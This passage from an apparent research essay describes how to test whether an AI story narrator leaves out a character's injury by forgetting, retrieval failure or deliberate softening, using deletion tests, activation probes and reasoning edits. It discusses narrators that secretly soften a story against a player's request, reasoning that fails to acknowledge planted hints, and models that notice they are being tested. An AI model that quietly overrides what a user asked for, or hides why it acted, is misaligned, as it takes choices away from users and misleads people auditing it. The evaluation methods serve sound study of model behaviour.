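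Supplying the fact helped Luke, the diary companion, much less. Sumida and colleagues used two calls to GPT-4.1-mini for each reply. The first searched the conversation history for up to five details relevant to the user's message, and the second wrote the reply with those details in its prompt as notes. The search found the right details in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those cases (77%).

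They conclude that the bottleneck is writing the reply. The numbers fit that conclusion, although the limit of one or two sentences per reply left Luke little room for details. The bare fact helped more in Feng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a picnic plan that ignores a pollen allergy is a worse reply than a sympathetic message that names no musician. The rope scene is closer to the picnic. Still, Luke's replies are a reason not to treat every omission that persists after a reminder as softening.

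Sumida and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. Four prompts raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of showing memory from 24.7% to between 27.4% and 34.2%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. A prompt that told GPT-5.5 to check for references to past conversations, find the relevant passage and work in specific details raised its rate from 47.9% to 72.6% when it had the full history. When it had only a summary, the same prompt added 16 points, so perhaps 8 of the 25 points depended on having the full history.

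In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues moved the hint to the start of the conversation. In the implicit version, the user only mentions a fact, such as having put a cello in the trunk. The explicit version is identical except that the user also asks for a reminder if they seem to have forgotten, without saying when that might happen. The results below are for GPT-4.1 on tasks that require tracking objects and situations.

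| | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds when needed | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| Reminds despite another request | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| Reminds when needed, after 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Silent when the risk is gone | 82.4% | 73.2% |

GPT-4.1 could therefore connect the cello to the end of the ride, but often didn't unless the user had asked it to watch for the problem. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a lack of initiative. However, the added sentence both marks the fact as important and makes an interruption welcome, so it is closer to the branch with both notes than to the one with only a reminder. An assistant that had noticed the cello but thought it would be intrusive to remind the user would improve in the same way. For Mara, the tester could separate the two effects by adding "this will take eight weeks to heal" to turn 12 in one version and permission for lasting harm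 in another.

Jia and colleagues compared 100 failed replies from their memory system, MindMem, with the recorded text that had gone into the model. The relevant memory was absent in 36 cases and present but unused in 64. They chose a set number of failures for each of five kinds of memory, so this split may not match the system's failures overall. The records also don't show why the memory went unused in the 64 cases. The model may have missed the memory's relevance, or MindMem's guidance may have misdirected it. In a story about an injury, the model might also have been softening the consequences. Reminder and permission branches could help separate these possibilities.

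### Retrieved for the question but not for the scene

A memory search based on the player's latest message may find the fracture for the recall question but not for the climb. According to AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, the service turns each stored memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Once a story no longer fits in the context window, the service also embeds the player's latest action and puts the closest matching memories in the prompt.

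The rope message is more similar to memories of cliffs and ladders than to a memory of a broken forearm. To find the fracture, the search would have to take into account that climbing requires two good hands. The narrator could make that connection, but it receives only the memories that the search retrieves.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, measured how often this happens to assistants. Each of their 125 tasks pairs a fact about the user with a request that the fact should affect, though the two share no obvious words or topic. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. Six memory systems answered direct questions about the facts correctly 76% to 100% of the time. For the indirect requests, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of cases, and at most 14.4% of the replies took it into account. When the researchers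 put the fact directly in the prompt, the same model, GPT-5-mini, used it 84% of the time.

The tasks are deliberately hard for this kind of search. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were too similar, so the failure rate in an ordinary story should be lower. Even so, in the paired test, a perfect score on recall questions with these memory systems is very weak evidence that the narrator had the fracture available when it wrote the climb.

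Small changes to the player's message can also affect what the search retrieves. In the *TriggerBench* tasks about objects and situations, a standard retrieval system fetched the necessary turn for 72.2% of the users' messages, but for only 24.1% when the same messages also asked for something else. If a player writes "I climb the rope and shout to Tobin to watch for riders," the search may retrieve memories of riders and miss the fall.

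How a memory relates to the current message probably matters too. *Madeleine* (2026) reports that two embedding models missed 11% to 13% of memories linked to the message by cause and effect, but 33% to 43% of those linked by a goal or a value. The memory of a broken promise may therefore be harder to find than that of a broken arm, unless the scene names the ferryman or his boat.

To detect these problems, the tester should search the saved prompt for the rope branch as well as the one for the recall question. Some role-play services show part of this information. Friends & Fables, for example, lets players see which memory searches its AI game master ran and what they returned. When the model recalls the fracture but the scene leaves it out, the two logs narrow down the cause:

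| Fracture in the recall input | Fracture in the rope input | What the logs suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The memory system didn't supply it for the scene |
| Yes | Yes | The narrator overlooked it, softened it or couldn't fit it in |
| No | Yes | The recall answer may be a guess, and the narrator still left out a fact it had |
| No | No | The answer is a guess or comes from another trace, such as a sling |

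A case can count as evidence that the narrator softened the consequence only if the fracture was in the input for the rope scene. If it was missing, a reminder will often repair the scene, and the tester could conclude that the narrator overlooks details when the search had actually failed to retrieve the fracture. For the same reason, all four branches should use the same retrieved text.

The correction can be large. In the earlier example, the model recalled 90 fractures and 90 lute cases, and the narration showed 27 and 54 of them. Suppose we find in the logs that 28 of the missing fractures and 6 of the missing lute cases never reached the narrator in the rope scene. The narrator's use rates then become $27/62 = 0.44$ and $54/84 = 0.64$, and the estimate of how much harm suppresses use falls from 0.50 to 0.32.

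## Signs that the model avoided the event on purpose

These checks don't explain every omission. The fracture was in the narrator's input for the rope scene, the model reports it correctly when asked, and the narrator still omits fractures more often than it omits lute details in matching cases. The model may have spared Mara on purpose, but "on purpose" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

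| Sense of "deliberate" | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The omission varies with harm | The narrator drops the fracture more often than the lute case | A comparison of matched harmful and harmless events |
| The narration steers around the event | The narrator gives Mara a staircase, so her arm never matters | Scenes that change when the tester removes the event from the history |
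| The model states a decision to spare someone | Its reasoning includes "she's had a hard day, so let her make the climb" | The statement, plus evidence that it affects the scene |

The estimate of $s$ from the matched events measures omission that varies with harm. Such omission doesn't require a plan, since training may simply have made painful sentences less probable. Steering requires more, because the fracture has to change what the narrator writes even when the text never mentions it. A stated decision to avoid the event is closest to what people usually mean by "deliberate".

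A recall question provides none of this evidence. We'd expect the answer "Mara broke her left forearm at the bridge" from a narrator that overlooked the injury, one that avoided it, or one that decided to spare her.

### The deletion test

To look for steering, the tester generates the same scene many times with the fracture in the history and many times without it. The second set uses the version of turn 12 in which Mara lands safely. That version is as long as the original, and the later turns contain no traces of the injury.

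The player's message has to leave the route open, so the tester might use "We need to get up to the ledge. What do we see?" instead of "I take hold of the rope." Suppose the narrator has Mara climb a rope in 40 of 100 scenes without the fracture and in 15 of 100 with it (all figures for Mara's story in this section are invented). The difference is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 37. The two sets differ only in turn 12 and its traces, so the fracture influenced the text even if none of the scenes mentions her arm. A narrator that had lost every trace of the fracture would write about the same number of climbs in both sets.

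The tester should count the climbs in all the scenes, including those that mention the injury. Suppose the narrator writes 40 climbs in each set of 100 scenes, one with the fracture and one without. In the set with the fracture, it mentions her arm in 25 of the climbs and in 5 of the other 60 scenes. Of the 70 scenes that don't mention it, only 15, or 21%, are climbs. Counting only those 70 scenes would make it look as if the narrator avoided climbs, even though it wrote as many as it did without the fracture.

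Fewer ropes could also be sensible plotting, since a good game master who remembers that Mara can't climb may offer a staircase so the story can continue. Running the lute version helps separate the two explanations.

| What happens at turn 12 | Rope scenes, narrator A | Rope scenes, narrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mara lands safely | 40% | 40% |
| The owner straps the lute case to her hand | 17% | 36% |
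| Mara breaks her forearm | 15% | 15% |

Narrator A seems to choose routes that a one-handed character can manage. Narrator B avoids the rope only when Mara is hurt, which looks more like an attempt to avoid dealing with the injury. This isn't conclusive, because a sensible companion would be more likely to send Mara to the stairs if she were injured than if she were carrying a lute.

The tester can get a clearer result by removing the detour and establishing that the rope is the only way up. If the narrator chose the detour because Mara's hand was useless, it should now have her fail or call for someone to haul her up. If it instead invents a ladder or stops treating the arm as a problem, that is better evidence that it is avoiding the injury.

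### Hidden words that shape a story

Counting ropes works only if the tester has guessed which feature of the scene will change. The tester can instead show a reader two scenes, one from each history, and ask which one comes from the story where Mara broke her arm. Holtzman and West (2026) used a similar method in *Can You Keep a Secret?* to test whether models can keep a word from influencing a story.

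In one experiment, each model was asked to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at a secret word, such as "violin". The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, the model writing the story had to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

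| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Same, with the reader told to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | not reported |
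| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but it leaked through the theme. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

The low scores in the middle column are also evidence of influence. GPT-5.4, as the reader, was wrong 91% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 91% of the time. When Opus had to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. The story seemed so unlike patience that the reader picked the other story.

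Telling the reader to look for conspicuous absences brought only Opus and Grok above 50%. So a judge who finds it suspicious that one of Mara's scenes doesn't mention her arm could easily be wrong. The tester needs to know what the narrator writes when there is nothing to avoid.

When told to avoid associations, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, though none of those had "lighthouse" as the secret word. The story that did took place in a hospital waiting room. The missing lighthouse is noticeable only because most of the other stories had one. It's weak evidence of deliberate avoidance, since three or four of the other 14 stories had no lighthouse either, so a story without one would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

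The same caution applies to the main results, because the 420 trials for each model in the first two columns reuse 15 stories, paired in every possible way. They provide much less evidence than 420 separate pairs would. The agreement between models is more persuasive than the significance tests. Four of the five models tested on two further sets of words also stayed above chance on both, although they scored only 60% to 70% with randomly chosen nouns.

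The results show that avoidance can leave a detectable mark, but the models had instructions to hide something, and Mara's narrator has none. Their prompts also contained little besides the secret, while in a 60-turn story many other events affect what the model writes. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to focus on a decoy word, its reader's accuracy for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%.

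A tester should therefore expect a weaker signal and plan for more scenes. If a reader could pick the right scene 55% of the time, the tester would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. Each scene should appear in only one comparison, and the order should vary because some models have a strong tendency to pick whichever text comes first.

### What activations can add

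If a model's internals are available, the tester can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with small models such as Llama 3 8B in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. In one task, the model had to find one value in a list of 100 random key-value pairs. Probes of the activations located the right entry almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly.

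The probes detected only where the answer was, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate information and still fail to use it. Their phrase for this, "know but don't tell", is therefore not evidence of secrecy. Models also failed on random strings of characters, and those failures can't be attempts to spare anyone.

In a later study, *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 25 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair differ in one passage, so that a later sentence contradicts one version and fits the other. At that sentence, probes could tell the versions apart about 80% of the time, but the models' own ratings hardly distinguished them. On a seven-point coherence scale, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the six models, gave them 6.47 and 4.61.

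The probes did much worse by the end of the story, and were close to chance for the smaller models. If a probe detects a contradiction as Mara closes her left hand on the rope, that is evidence that the model's activations register the conflict at that moment. It doesn't show that the model chose the conflict, or that it could report it three paragraphs later.

The point in the text where the tester takes the reading also matters. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, moves them and takes them out, followed by a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the question were right nearly 90% of the time about whether an object was in that box, but less than 30% of the time about which of the seven boxes an object was in. Tang and colleagues conclude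 that models collect the relevant facts once a question specifies what is needed, rather than keeping a running record of the world.

If stories work the same way, the recall question itself prompts the model to put together "Mara has a broken forearm", so activations from the recall branch would be a poor guide to those in the rope branch. The tester should read the activations in the rope branch, just before the narrator's reply.

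Even there, a probe detects information rather than a motive. To link that information to avoidance, the tester has to change the activations and see whether the scene changes. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment of this general kind. Disabling narrative-related components impaired story completion and answers to questions about stories more than disabling random components did, but had no comparable effect on a science quiz. For Mara, the tester would find and disable components that are active when the narrator drops an injury. If the fracture came back and the lute case didn't appear more often, this would be strong evidence of a mechanism that responds to harm.

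Newer tools turn activations into readable text, which might include a sentence like "I should go easy on her". In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the starting examples came from a model asked to imagine what such thoughts would sound like. A description that reads as a kind thought about Mara could therefore partly reflect the style of those examples.

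These tools can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in a related tool, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If the description of the rope scene leaves out the arm, the activations may still contain information about it.

Dubach also reports that the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary chats. A narrator that suspects a test may treat Mara's injuries differently, so planted events should read like the rest of the story.

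### Decisions in the written reasoning

With a reasoning model, a stated decision to spare a character would appear in the written reasoning, for example "The player has already lost two fights, so I'll let Mara reach the ledge." "Keep the pace up" doesn't count, because it would apply equally to the lute case. Counting stated decisions in both versions of the story helps to tell softening from forgetting.

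Often the tester can't read the model's reasoning. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, said that users and developers would see at most a summary of a model's hidden reasoning. A summary could easily leave out one sentence about Mara.

The model may have avoided the event to spare her even if its reasoning never mentions this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

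A stated decision may also have little effect on the scene. Suppose that in 30 of 100 runs, the reasoning contains a sentence about sparing Mara, and the narrator leaves out the fracture in 27 of those 30. If the tester can edit the reasoning, they should delete that sentence and have the model continue from there, then rerun the same 30 scenes with the sentence left in for comparison. If only 12 of the 30 scenes without the sentence leave out the fracture, the sentence probably mattered. If 26 still do, something else caused most of the omissions.

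Written explanations deserve some weight as evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when reasoning texts were used instead. So a statement about sparing Mara is worth following up, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even with an explanation.

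### Asking the model why

"Why did you leave out Mara's injury?" is much harder for the model to answer than "What injuries does Mara have?" because the transcript describes her injuries but doesn't record what caused the omission.

The model can still produce a convincing reply. The fall and the two-handed climb are in the transcript, the question implies that leaving out the injury needs explaining, and the model's training data contains many examples of authors discussing their choices. A reply like "I didn't want to slow the scene down" fits the transcript whether or not pace influenced the omission.

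Healthy people also routinely give plausible reasons for their choices that don't match how they made those choices, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found in a 1977 paper cited in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026).

Models also seem quick to take the blame. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models explained their judgments about an author's age after learning the right answer. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model made the judgment. The phrase counts can't establish that on their own, but they do suggest that a model accused of sparing Mara may well admit to it.

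Researchers disagree about how well models can report their own internal states. In experiments by Lindsey (2025), Anthropic's Claude models sometimes noticed when he had added a concept directly to their activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported this as tampering with their activations too. The models may have detected only that something was unusual, and explaining why an injury is missing from a scene would take much more specific self-knowledge.

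*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable and finds support for a functional form of introspection. It requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, to come from that state rather than from the model's earlier output, and to draw on a representation of the state itself. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that an artificially induced "pain" state could change a model's behaviour and show up in its activations, while questions about it drew reports at a rate at most 2.2 percentage points above control conditions. If a tendency to avoid injuries is similar, a model's denial that it avoided one on purpose is no more reliable than a confession that it did.

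Two controls can expose an invented explanation:

- **Ask about an omission that never happened.** In the copy where Mara lands safely, there is no injury to leave out. If the model still explains that it wanted to protect the mood, it will give that reason with or without a cause.
- **Ask a different model.** Give it the transcript and ask why the narrator left out the injury. If it offers the same reasons, the narrator's explanation could have come from the transcript alone.

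The model's explanation can still suggest what to test next. If the explanation is that it was sparing the player, the tester can run a branch that permits lasting harm. The fracture should return in that branch if the explanation is correct.

### When softening is the right choice

Sometimes the developer or the player asks for softening. The developer of a storytelling app for young children may rule out lasting injuries, and a player may write "nothing sad tonight, please". A narrator that lets Mara's arm heal is then following instructions, even though the test would record a high $s$.

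OpenAI's current guidance supports this reading. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the version of the Model Spec published on October 29, 2026 lets developers direct their apps within OpenAI's limits and lets users guide the model within the limits set by both. Under the spec, models should also understand what people want rather than follow their words literally. In an example from the 2025 version that is close to role-play, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to override the default against swearing. By the same logic, a player who sets up a grim survival story has probably already accepted broken arms.

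The guidance gives less support to a narrator that secretly softens a story. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The warning applies to a narrator that heals Mara after the player has asked for harsh consequences, though the passage isn't about fiction. The model is allowed to raise a concern and help the user reflect, so the narrator could pause the story and ask.

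thezvi contrasts these rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. For a narrator built on Claude, a tester may therefore find it harder to point to a single rule that an omission follows or breaks, and may have to judge whether the choice was a considerate one.

Signs of distress are the hardest case. If the player mentions at turn 58 that they have just come home from hospital with a broken arm, describing Mara's useless hand in detail may be unkind. But the player might find it comforting to play a heroine with the same injury, so it is better to ask than to guess.

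A refusal can also depend on the user's age. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mode for under-18s is supposed to refuse all role-play, and that testers from the watchdog Common Sense Media found this block worked. If a service treats the test account as a teenager's, its refusals are not evidence of how the model narrates for adults.

The tester can check whether distress explains the softening by running the story with and without the hospital message. If the narrator shows the fracture in 60% of scenes without the message and 25% with it, but shows the lute case in about 60% either way, it is responding to the player's situation. If it shows the fracture in only 25% of scenes in both versions, the message can't be the reason.

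The tester should also record whether the narrator told the player it was softening the story. For example, it might say, "I've let Mara's arm heal early, since you've had a rough day. Tell me if you'd rather keep the injury." This changes the story as much as a silent omission does, but the player can undo it because they know about it.
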